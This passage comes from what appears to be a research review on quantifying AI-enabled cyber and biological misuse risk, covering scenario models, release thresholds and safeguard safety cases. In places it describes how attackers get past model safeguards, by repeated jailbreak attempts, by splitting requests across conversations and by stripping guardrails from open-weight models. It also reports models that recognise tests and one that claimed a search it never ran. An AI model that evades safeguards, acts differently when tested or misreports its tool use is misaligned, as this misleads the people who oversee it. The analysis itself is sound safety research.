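Murray and colleagues left out access because people can still get around the safeguards of even the most advanced AI systems. They suggest that a later version could multiply by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. That probability should apply only to the harm AI adds. Multiplying the full $144 million by one-eighth would give $18 million, less than half the baseline, because it would also reduce the harm attackers cause without AI.

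The risk estimate leaves out new defences on the expectation that attackers will adopt AI sooner than defenders. This is a good reason to ignore defences for a few months after a release, but a weaker one for an estimate that covers several years.

Ignoring any link between the success rate and the number of attackers matters less in the example. Suppose there is an even chance of 200 or 400 groups, and an even chance of a 4% or 12% success rate. The averages are still 300 groups and 8%. Expected harm is still $144 million if the two are unrelated, but it rises to $168 million if the larger number of groups always comes with the higher success rate. SaferAI's simulations probably capture some of this effect, because they take all the factors from one expert at a time.

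An analyst who overlooks some attack routes will underestimate total harm and, unless AI also makes those routes easier, overestimate how much AI multiplies it. Suppose every attack has an extra 2% chance of succeeding by a route the analyst overlooked. Including that chance raises harm with AI from $144 million to $177 million and the baseline from $40 million to $55 million, so AI multiplies harm by 3.2 instead of 3.6.

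Extreme losses could be a much bigger problem. If one successful attack in a thousand costs $1 billion and the rest cost $1 million, the average cost is about $2 million, and every dollar figure in the example doubles. Past data may well not show this, because at the baseline rate of 40 successes a year, there is an 82% chance that five years of records contain no billion-dollar attack. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a range around the average damage, not how bad the worst attacks could be, and they recommend modelling such attacks separately.

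The effect of treating each step as a success or a failure is harder to predict. A gang that copies only half of a company's files would count as having failed, even though it could still demand a ransom, so the estimate may be too low. But a gang that gets in and sets off an alarm would count as having fully succeeded at that step, so its chances at the next step would be overestimated. Because SaferAI's models include only essential steps, they also miss some of the ways AI could help attackers.

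There is no reason to expect the errors in opposite directions to cancel out. In the example, the access assumption alone changes the estimate of AI's added harm by a factor of eight, far more than the missing link or the unlisted routes do. For attacks that cause a few enormous losses, how damage is treated could matter more than access.

### Adding up scenarios

An official deciding whether to allow a release would want to know the total risk, not just the risk from one kind of attack. In general:

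total harm = sum of the scenarios − harm counted twice + harm that no scenario covers

Both corrections arise in SaferAI's scenario about selling stolen passwords. Most of the harm occurs when a buyer uses the passwords to attack the victim, so Murray and colleagues include a rough estimate of the harm from later ransomware attacks. If another scenario covers ransomware gangs that buy passwords, adding the two scenarios' totals counts the same losses twice. The estimate also leaves out harm from other uses of the passwords. Murray and colleagues suggest linking the risk models, so that the output of the seller's scenario becomes an input to the buyer's.

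Suppose, with invented numbers, that the password scenario causes $30 million in losses a year and the ransomware scenario causes $144 million, with $20 million appearing in both. The two scenarios together account for $154 million, because the shared $20 million is counted only once. If other attacks cause a further $100 million, which someone has to estimate without a detailed scenario, the total is $254 million.

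*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) deals with the missing harm by starting from the total worldwide cost of cybercrime, estimated at $500 billion a year. The estimate comes from Lukošiūtė, Halstead and Righetti, whose 90% interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The paper divides the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, from password theft to attacks on a whole country, so that together they account for the full amount.

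Anterola and colleagues chose the number of attacks, the success rate and the damage for each of ten kinds of attack so that the ten amounts would add up to $500 billion. The total comes from surveys and spending data, but they divided it largely by their own judgement. They point out that if one amount is wrong, another must be wrong too, because the total is fixed. They also treat the ten kinds of attack as separate, although a criminal may steal passwords to launch a ransomware attack.

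Knowing the baseline total also isn't enough to estimate how much AI would increase the part of existing cybercrime that no scenario covers. Applying the average increase from the detailed scenarios would probably overestimate it because of how SaferAI selected those scenarios.

### Narrow scenarios and new attacks

Murray and colleagues narrowed their scenarios until experts could make estimates for them. A narrow scenario covers less of the harm, so an analyst who wants a total has to scale up the estimate.

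Suppose an expert can estimate the harm from one narrow kind of attack to within a factor of 2, but knows its share of all cybercrime harm only to within a factor of 5. Dividing the harm by the share gives a total that is uncertain by a factor of about 5.8, if the errors are independent. If the expert could have guessed the total directly to within a factor of 4, using the detailed scenario has made the estimate less precise. The scenario may still show which step of the attack to defend, which the direct guess couldn't do.

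Murray and colleagues choose mostly familiar attacks, which creates another gap. They mention that experts have raised the possibility of an AI agent using AI worms to attack self-driving cars, but they defend their selection by arguing that new kinds of attack will probably be a small part of the risk over the 12 months they consider. This is plausible for common cybercrime, but the argument weakens the further ahead an analyst looks and the faster AI improves.

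An analyst can also leave out an attack because it seems unrealistic. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a case reported by Anthropic, in which a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in about a month and extort them. A few years earlier, an analyst might well have dismissed such a complex attack by an unskilled attacker. Deciding which combinations of attacker and attack are realistic therefore already depends on a guess about how much AI helps unskilled attackers.

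The analyst can account for attacks that nobody has thought of only by adding a general allowance, such as 20%, to the total. No hacking test could show whether that allowance was right.

### Setting a threshold

All these choices affect whether an AI system exceeds a risk threshold. Suppose a regulator decides that the AI system in the invented example may add no more than $50 million in harm a year. The system adds $104 million with full access, $32 million if defenders respond, and $13 million if one actor in eight has access. The regulator would block the release in the first case and allow it in the other two.

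The risk limit may also depend on how much of the total harm the scenario represents. Murray and colleagues propose translating a limit on total risk into a limit for each scenario, based on how the scenario relates to the wider category of attacks. If the overall limit is $1 billion and the scenario represents 5% of the harm, the scenario's limit is $50 million, and the full-access estimate of $104 million exceeds it. At 20%, the limit rises to $200 million and the same estimate is below it.

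AI companies mostly avoid these calculations by setting capability thresholds. Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, criticise many of the companies' cyber thresholds for relying only on benchmarks or narrow threat scenarios, with little connection to evidence of harm.

The thresholds already include parts of a scenario. Amazon's refers to a moderately skilled attacker, such as someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, and Microsoft's to an attacker with low to medium skill. An AI system that helped only experts might cross neither threshold, however much damage the experts did. One of OpenAI's thresholds covers systems that remove bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, without specifying the attacker's skill. Google's requires "additional expected harm at severe scale", so evaluators need some estimate of harm to tell whether a system has crossed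 it.

Jackson and colleagues want quantitative thresholds and propose calculating the risk with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a set of linked variables, such as an attacker's skill and the chance of a break-in, in which the probability of each variable depends on the ones that feed into it. SaferAI's risk models are also Bayesian networks. The main advantage of Bayesian networks is that analysts can combine different kinds of evidence and update the result when more arrives.

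An analyst might initially consider full access ($144 million) and access for one actor in eight ($53 million) equally likely, which gives an expected harm of $98.5 million. A report then comes out that would be four times as likely under full access as under restricted access. The probability of full access rises to 80%, and expected harm rises to about $126 million. Weighting both access conditions is better than picking one. But evidence can only update variables that the analyst has included, so a network with no variable for defenders would produce the same estimate however much defences improved.

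### One AI system, five release conditions

Anterola and colleagues try to set a minimum threshold for all companies by estimating the harm from an AI system as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. For each kind of attack, they estimate how many extra attempts AI would enable, how often these would succeed and how much each success would cost. They then adjust the result for how the developer releases the system.

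| Who can use the system | Estimated added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's online service | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, through a service with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Approved customers only | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff only | Less than $0.01 billion |

The estimate for a downloadable system is more than 400 times the estimate for approved customers, even though capability is the same in both cases. Anterola and colleagues chose the assumptions behind this difference. For example, they assume that a downloadable system causes twice as much harm as an online service. They describe the access figures as targets for auditors to check, and say they haven't measured how well any company's safeguards work.

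The test score affects the risk figure much less. Anterola and colleagues use results from The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, to set the success rate for attacks on large companies. Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts, which leads to the estimate of $67.9 billion in added harm for a public online service. A system that finished 2 of 10 would add $55.9 billion, and one that never finished would still add $49.9 billion. Most of the estimated harm comes from phishing, payment fraud and other common crimes, and Anterola and colleagues set the success rates for those without using this test.

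Anterola and colleagues also have two estimates of the same success rate. The test gives 60%, but multiplying the estimates for each step, which come mostly from SaferAI's small-business ransomware scenario, gives 8.4%. They use 60% and leave the sevenfold difference as an open question. Using 8.4% would reduce the total to about $52 billion.

Anterola and colleagues make a less obvious assumption that matters more, which is that the higher success rates apply only to the extra attacks that AI makes possible. In their estimate for password theft, AI adds 20% more attempts, and these succeed 12% of the time, while existing attempts still succeed 10% of the time. If existing attacks also succeeded at the higher rates, the total would be about $164 billion instead of $67.9 billion.

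Anterola and colleagues calculate that the total would fall to $30.7 billion if AI helped defenders prevent 75% of the added harm from common crimes, and to $18.25 billion if it helped them prevent all of that harm. They suspect that defences against common crimes are already fairly advanced, but have no measurements to support this.

The paper compares its results with $1 billion, a figure from a California law on catastrophic AI risk. The estimated harm from publicly releasing a system like Mythos Preview is far above this figure in every version of the calculation. The paper presents this as its most reliable conclusion about harm. But $1 billion is only 0.2% of the paper's $500 billion baseline, so almost anything that helps ordinary criminals a little would exceed it. The law also applies the figure to a single incident, whereas the paper's estimate adds up a year of mostly small crimes.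 The paper acknowledges this mismatch and uses the legal figure only as a rough guide.

For approved customers, the estimate is below $1 billion, but this depends almost entirely on the assumed access figures. To stay below the limit, safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. The required figure is about 7% at the low end of the baseline interval and about 0.7% at the high end.

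Anterola and colleagues propose requiring a developer to add safeguards once its system's success rate on The Last Ones is distinguishable from zero, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. They argue that finishing the whole attack is an important change in capability, whatever the estimated harm. The threshold is easier to check because it doesn't use a dollar figure, but it is also another capability threshold, with the scenario built into the test.

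Anterola and colleagues try to keep a single lucky attempt from triggering the threshold by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. With the type of interval they chose, however, one success is always enough. A system with a true success rate of 5% would have a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in 10 attempts and a 99% chance in 100. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts, which they say testers should fix in advance.

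### Why there is no biological threshold yet

Anterola and colleagues apply the same method to biological weapons and conclude that they can't yet set a threshold. An analyst can correct estimates for hacking against crime records, but they find no usable record of the number of sophisticated biological attacks attempted, the chance of success or the harm. Nobody can therefore check experts' estimates against real attacks.

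Anterola and colleagues also find no single test that covers the whole attack, that other researchers have validated, and that AI systems haven't already mastered. They consider Anthropic's trials with people the most relevant evidence, but other researchers can't repeat them. In these trials, Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so these differences could be due to chance.

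The structure of the attack is also uncertain. If an attacker has several ways to complete a stage, modelling only one makes the estimate too low. For example, if each route has a 10% chance of success, a stage with three independent routes has about a 27% chance. With two such stages, the chance of completing the whole attack is more than seven times the single-route estimate. Anterola and colleagues think that two of their six stages may have alternative routes, but leave the question to a wider group of experts.

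One possible future threshold would use a simulation to combine experts' estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of an attack. The threshold might apply if AI at least doubled the chance of a successful attack in 10% or more of the simulated results. The increase would have to come mainly from the stages that require physical work or practical skill, because AI is already good at providing information. Under this rule, greater uncertainty among the experts could trigger the threshold even if their typical estimate stayed the same. Nobody has yet collected the estimates for each stage.

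The scale of the scenario would still affect what the threshold covers. Anterola and colleagues focus on attacks with mass casualties, whereas the California law applies to a single incident with more than 50 deaths. An AI system could therefore make smaller attacks much more likely without crossing the threshold, even though the law counts some of those attacks as catastrophic.

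## From available capability to actual misuse: access, safeguards and use

Anterola and colleagues had to assume how much each release condition reduces harm. OpenAI applied such conditions when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, setting different terms for different users of the same model.

OpenAI had concluded that GPT-6 Astra could find unknown software flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity defenders, would get the model first, and that paying ChatGPT users and developers would get it within days. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get its most advanced hacking features. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in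 check* described what everyone else would get.

| User | Access to Astra's hacking skills at launch |
|---|---|
| A small group of testers | The most advanced features |
| Vetted defenders in the Daybreak Blue tier | Advanced security work, some time after the testers |
| Paying ChatGPT users and developers | Defensive tasks such as code review, but no writing of exploits |
| Accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk | More refusals and closer monitoring |

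Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says its results were obtained with Daybreak Blue access, not the ordinary configuration. An analyst who used them to estimate what a criminal could do with a $20 subscription would be assuming that the criminal had passed OpenAI's vetting or defeated its safeguards.

In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That rate doesn't measure the share of criminals Astra would stop, because a criminal may try more than once. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried 20 would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also screens requests with separate classifiers and monitors accounts, which should make repeated attempts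 harder, but the refusal rate doesn't show by how much.

How often a model responds to hacking requests can depend heavily on the user's terms of access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Sol, from the previous generation, responded to 1.5% of requests for advanced hacking work. Defenders in the Daybreak Blue tier got the same model without the system-level filters, but it responded to only 2%, presumably because the model itself had learned to refuse. A more permissive version for the Daybreak Red tier responded to 95%. A risk model that treated removing the filters as full access would have greatly overestimated how often Blue-tier users got a response.

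Release terms also change within months. In November, OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* describes the model as a version of Astra trained for authorised research into software flaws. An estimate based on Astra's release terms in September would already need revising.

Early access for defenders may reduce the risk from later, wider access. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the EU's cyber agency used the company's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and that all four have fixes available. But OpenAI admits that its safeguards sometimes block legitimate security work. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), some researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers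 who use downloadable models with the guardrails removed.

### What the attacker could do instead

Even an attacker who can get past the safeguards may decide not to. He has to know that the model can help, and it has to be better than what he already uses. If he cares only about money, he will prefer the model when

(c + e) / p < m

Here c is the price of running the model once, e is the cost of getting past the safeguards for that run, p is the chance that the run succeeds, and m is the price of getting the same result another way.

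GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. Suppose a gang would succeed in half its runs against similar companies, and could instead buy a working password to one of them for $1,000. Without safeguards, each success costs $336, so the gang uses the model. If getting past the safeguards costs $400 a run, each success costs $1,136, and the gang buys passwords. Even safeguards that can be bypassed deter this gang from using the model if they add more than $332 to the cost of each run.

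The gang still breaks into companies, so the safeguards prevent only the extra attacks that cheaper break-ins would have allowed. The added cost e can also fall quickly. If a jailbreak costs $400 to find but works for 100 runs, it adds $4 to each. The deterrent effect therefore depends on both how hard jailbreaks are to discover and how fast the developer finds and fixes them.

A hacking test gives rough values for p and c, but m and the attacker's budget come from a description of the attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) criticises developers for often leaving such descriptions unstated, and calls on them to specify six attributes before testing: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

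### Models that anyone can download

For an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, e may be close to zero. Once one person has trained the safeguards out of a copy and shared it, nobody else has to repeat the work. Zhang points out that the developer also can't monitor users, ban them or recall the model.

Open-weight models limit what safeguards on other models can achieve. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed models by six months to a year. If that gap held for hacking, anyone could download a model with Astra's abilities between March and September 2027. OpenAI's safeguards would then have only delayed the added harm, though the delay would give defenders time to prepare. The gap may be different for hacking, and a criminal would still have to pay for the computers to run a large model.

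The risk a new model adds also depends on which models attackers can already download. Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time without AI, 6% with a free open-weight model and 8% with a new closed one. The new model adds 6 percentage points for an attacker who would otherwise have no AI, but only 2 for one who would otherwise use the free model. Developers call this addition marginal risk, and Zhang notes that comparing results requires a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. In August 2025, OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss-120b on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. It scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model, and other open-weight models did about as well. By this measure, withholding gpt-oss would have denied attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere.

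### Measuring how long safeguards delay an attacker

A developer that can no longer use the inability argument has to argue instead that its safeguards keep the risk low. Shah and colleagues call this a control safety case. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.)

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which AISI wrote with outside researchers, describes an imaginary developer that wants to show its AI assistant doesn't raise the expected harm from novices above a set limit. Novices are individuals with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt at misuse counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

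First, specialists in the threat write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps leading to the harm. A paid red team then tries to get past the safeguards and obtain useful answers. Its members can reword requests, split them into parts and start with the easiest ones. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant without safeguards) and records how long the tester took. These results give a curve relating the time spent trying to defeat the safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

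The developer doesn't actually ban testers' accounts during the test, because testers who kept losing their accounts would have little time to look for weaknesses. Instead, it tells a tester when a ban would have happened and adds the time needed to replace the account to the tester's total. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. For instance, if a tester takes 10 days to fulfil 20 requests and would have lost two accounts that each take 5 days to replace, the total is 20 days. Experts have to adjust for stolen identities, which real attackers could use but the testers can't.

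Clymer and colleagues then convert the delay into harm with an uplift model:

added harm per year = a × D × (P_post − P_none)

where a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage per success. P_post is the average chance of success with the safeguarded assistant, and P_none is the chance without any assistant. Each is an average over how long attackers are willing to keep trying:

P = ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

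The function p(t) gives the chance of success for someone who invests time t, and f(t) describes how many attackers invest that much. (The paper's formula for the risk without an assistant uses the curve for an unguarded one, but its definitions make clear that this is a misprint.) The red team's result enters through a third equation:

p_post(t + E) = p_pre(t)

If the work takes time t with an unguarded assistant, and getting past the safeguards takes time E, an attacker needs t + E to have the same chance of success.

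In an invented example, safeguards double the time every attack takes. An attacker using an assistant without safeguards has a 1% chance of success after one month of work, 3% after two, 10% after four and 20% after eight.

| Time before giving up | Share of attempts | No assistant | Unguarded assistant | Safeguarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 60% | 0.5% | 3% | 1% |
| 4 months | 30% | 2% | 10% | 3% |
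| 8 months | 10% | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Average | | 1.4% | 6.8% | 2.5% |

If there are ten attempts a year and each success causes $100 million in damage, the assistant adds $54 million in expected harm a year without safeguards and $11 million with them. The safeguards reduce harm because more attackers give up before they succeed; the number of attempts stays the same.

### What the safety case still assumes

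Only the delay, E, comes directly from testing the safeguards. Experts use capability tests to help estimate how success without safeguards depends on time. They also estimate the number of attempts, the attackers' patience, the damage and the chance of success without AI. The argument also relies on them to decide which path to harm matters and to confirm that the assistant adds little risk in any other way.

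These judgements can matter more than the test. If 60% of the attackers in the example persisted for eight months and only 10% gave up after two, the safeguarded assistant would add about $34 million a year instead of $11 million. If attackers persisted only as long as in the original example, but the assistant attracted new ones and doubled the number of attempts to 20, it would add $36 million. The red team's result is the same in all three cases. Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of attempts, whereas Righetti assumes that a capable AI would make people without PhDs twice as likely to try.

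They describe some of their assumptions as false but say that all of them can be made conservative, so that they err towards overestimating the risk. One assumption that needs care is that attackers make the same requests as they would to an unguarded assistant, however long the safeguards delay them. If the delay made everything take four times as long, an attacker in the example with four months to spend would have a 1% chance of success, compared with 2% without any AI. In reality, he would stop using the assistant. Unless the analyst sets the chance of success without AI as a minimum, the model will count attacks that would have succeeded without AI as prevented by the safeguards.

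The estimate also has to change after release. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* warns that new ways around the safeguards will emerge and that more people will look for them. Clymer and colleagues therefore keep the red team working throughout deployment, with access to any jailbreaks that appear online. If the estimated risk is about to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

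To check whether a month is soon enough, they simulated a jailbreak that suddenly defeats every safeguard. With their example inputs, risk took three months to exceed the limit, because attackers still had to do the rest of the work.

That delay is plausible for a novice growing viruses in a laboratory, but much less so for hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, so a criminal with a working jailbreak could complete more than 40 such runs, one after another, within the month. Clymer and colleagues leave fast attacks as an open problem. They also acknowledge that their argument is harder to make when there are many routes to harm, because no set of requests is likely to represent them all.

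### Predicting answers that no test has produced

Another approach starts from the queries a model receives, without specifying how an attack would unfold. A test may use a thousand queries while the released model handles billions, so a harmful answer that never appears in the test could still appear many times in deployment.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often a language model will give harmful answers. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query it refused once may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer, which the paper calls the query's elicitation probability. These chances add up over many queries, so a million queries, each with a one-in-a-million chance, together have a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

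The queries with the highest probabilities often account for much of the risk, and a small test probably won't include the worst of them. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. They give each query a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

where 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ, and a (which is negative) and b come from the data. This is equivalent to

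−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches, and the constants are C = e^(b/a) and k = −1/a.

Suppose one query in 100 has at least a 0.0001% chance of getting a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.01% chance. If Q is this chance, −ln Q falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, it will be about 6.1 at 10,000 queries and 4.1 at 100,000, which correspond to chances of 0.2% and 1.7%. The developer can therefore expect the worst of 100,000 queries to get a harmful answer about once in every 60 tries, even if the test produced no harmful answers.

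Jones and colleagues tested whether a small sample of queries can predict the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set. An AI model wrote 100,000 requests for instructions for making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The samples contained 100 to 1,000 queries, and the larger sets contained 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

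Across all sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the ones that missed must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of these errors concern tiny probabilities, where even a huge ratio makes little practical difference. Underestimates are the more dangerous error for a developer, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

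Most of these experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, or a keyword within it, because that takes little compute. In a smaller test with complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. But this test also counted any answer containing the keyword as useful, and such an answer can still be useless to an attacker.

The method doesn't need an attack path, but it needs test queries that resemble those the model will receive after release. In the experiments, both sets of queries came from the same AI-written pool, and the simulated attackers didn't learn from refusals. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt. They also never tested the method on more than a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, which is far smaller than the increase from a few thousand to billions.

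### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to make the queries more realistic by taking them from its users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real ChatGPT conversations, remove the last answer and have an unreleased model write a new one. Another AI model checks the new answers for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving the user about which tools it has used. The researchers use the share of answers that show each behaviour to predict how often it will occur after release, and can later check the prediction against real use.

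The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The rates predicted by the replays correlated closely with the actual rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), and most were within a factor of two to five of them. For behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the replays correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. For the behaviours that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covered, the replays were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

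But for GPT-5.4, the replays predicted rates no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. The high correlation probably arises largely because common behaviours tend to stay common. The replays did beat the no-change assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half. The worst error was for a behaviour in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product.

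Another advantage of replays is that models are less likely to recognise them as tests than they are ordinary tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of transcripts from ordinary tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of replays. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would with a customer.

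Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's conversations, but Williams and colleagues also tested their method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with OpenAI's conversations to 2.44 with WildChat, which is surprisingly good for data that old.

The main experiments left out business customers, developers who connect to the model through their own software, and users of OpenAI's coding agent. This matters for hacking because an attacker who wants an agent to break into a network would probably not use the ordinary chat window. Replaying an agent's work is also harder than replaying a chat, since the agent's next step depends on files and websites that may have changed. Williams and colleagues gave another AI model access to the original code and records and had it imitate the tools' responses. A third model could barely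 distinguish the simulated work from real work.

OpenAI used a similar method for Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is evidence about whether the model oversteps when employees give it ordinary work, but it provides very little evidence about misuse by criminals.

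### From a harmful answer to harm

A replay or an extrapolation produces a count of answers, and someone has to decide which of them are misuse. For hacking, the text alone is often not enough to tell. A request to write an exploit may come from a Daybreak Red customer checking a client's software or from a gang planning to attack it, and the correct answer is the same for both.

To estimate damage, an analyst also needs to know what share of harmful answers lead to harm that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Suppose a developer predicts one harmful hacking answer per 100,000 conversations, and the model has a billion conversations a year, which makes 10,000 harmful answers. If 1% of them enable an attack that wouldn't otherwise have succeeded, the model causes 100 extra successful attacks a year, but if only 0.01% do, it causes one. The conversations don't show what users did next or what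 they could have done without the model, so the analyst has to assume the share or estimate it from other data.

Replays can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. In principle, an analyst could estimate the frequency of such failures by applying Jones and colleagues' extrapolation to real conversations. But the fitted line would still be based on people who used the previous model, and a model that can break into companies by itself may attract users who had no interest in its predecessor. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show how well replays would work after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

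An attacker can also split a harmful project into innocent-looking questions and spread them over several conversations. Clymer and colleagues let their red team split requests, so their estimate of the delay includes this tactic. Williams and colleagues grade only the final answer in each conversation, so their method could miss such a project. OpenAI has extended its monitoring of high-risk users across conversations to address this kind of problem, but that helps only if the attacker keeps using the same account or OpenAI can link the accounts.

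An attacker who switches to an open-weight model disappears from the developer's data. If harmful requests fall by half after a developer tightens its safeguards, the developer can't tell from its own records whether the attackers who stopped gave up or downloaded another model.

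## Forecasting misuse from observed incidents and expert judgement

When an attacker switches to another model, the first developer loses track of them, but some of the attacker's victims still go to the police. Crime statistics therefore cover attackers that no developer can see, and a forecaster can use them without knowing how any of the attacks worked. The simplest tool is a growth model, which fits a curve to a series such as reported losses, recorded incidents or the attack campaigns that developers have detected, then extends the curve with a range to allow for error.

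### Fitting a curve to the FBI's losses

If losses grow by the same proportion every year, they follow an exponential curve:

L(t) = L₀ × e^(gt)

L₀ is the loss in the starting year, t is the number of years since then, and g is the growth rate. The logarithm of L(t) is a straight line with slope g, so the curve is easy to fit. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) has the losses for the past six years.

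| Year | Reported losses | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.31, or growth of about 36% a year, and gives a forecast of $30.9 billion for 2026. The 95% interval around the logarithm of that forecast is

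± 2.78 × s × √(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

where s is the typical distance of the data from the line (0.11), n is the number of years (6), t̄ is their midpoint, and 2.78 is the multiplier for so few data points. The interval runs from about $20 billion to $47 billion. Losses could fall slightly or more than double, and the model would still not be clearly wrong.

The model's forecast can also be too high when past data look smooth. A fit to the data up to 2024 would have predicted $24.8 billion for 2025, 19% above the actual figure. Repeating the previous year's growth would have given $22.0 billion, only 6% too high. The model assumes a constant growth rate, but growth has slowed since 2021.

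Some things can't grow exponentially for long. The share of criminals who use AI can't exceed 100%, for example, and for such cases forecasters often use a logistic curve:

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, r is the speed of adoption, and t₀ is the date when adoption reaches half of the ceiling. The early part of this curve looks much like an exponential curve, so early data contain very little information about K.

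The FBI's count of complaints that mention AI is an extreme example of the problem. There were 22,364 in 2025, or 2.2% of all complaints, but the FBI didn't record such mentions in 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend to fit. Suppose adoption follows a logistic curve with r = 0.69 per year. With a ceiling of 100%, the share would be 4.3% after one year and 42% after five. With a ceiling of 10%, it would be 3.6% after one year and 9% after five. A second year of data would hardly help distinguish between the two ceilings.

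### What a growth model assumes

None of these calculations includes an attacker, a target or a method. But the forecaster assumes that whatever drove past growth will continue, that victims and police will keep recording crime in the same way, and that the chosen series is a suitable reference class for the harm.

The choice of series can matter more than the choice of curve. The FBI publishes three years of losses by type of crime for people aged 60 and over:

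| Type of crime | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 as a multiple of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $1,243 million | $1,834 million | $3,519 million | 2.8 |
| Business email compromise | $382 million | $385 million | $568 million | 1.5 |
| Data breach | $23.9 million | $28.5 million | $48.6 million | 2.0 |
| Phishing | $3.4 million | $20.2 million | $77.0 million | 23 |
| Ransomware | $0.64 million | $0.04 million | $5.6 million | 8.9 |
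| SIM swap (hijacking a phone number) | $15.1 million | $6.3 million | $6.7 million | 0.4 |

Someone forecasting the harm from AI-written scams could justify using either the investment fraud row or the phishing row, and would get very different answers. Ransomware losses in this age group rose 131-fold in one year, which mostly shows how much a few large cases can change a small total.

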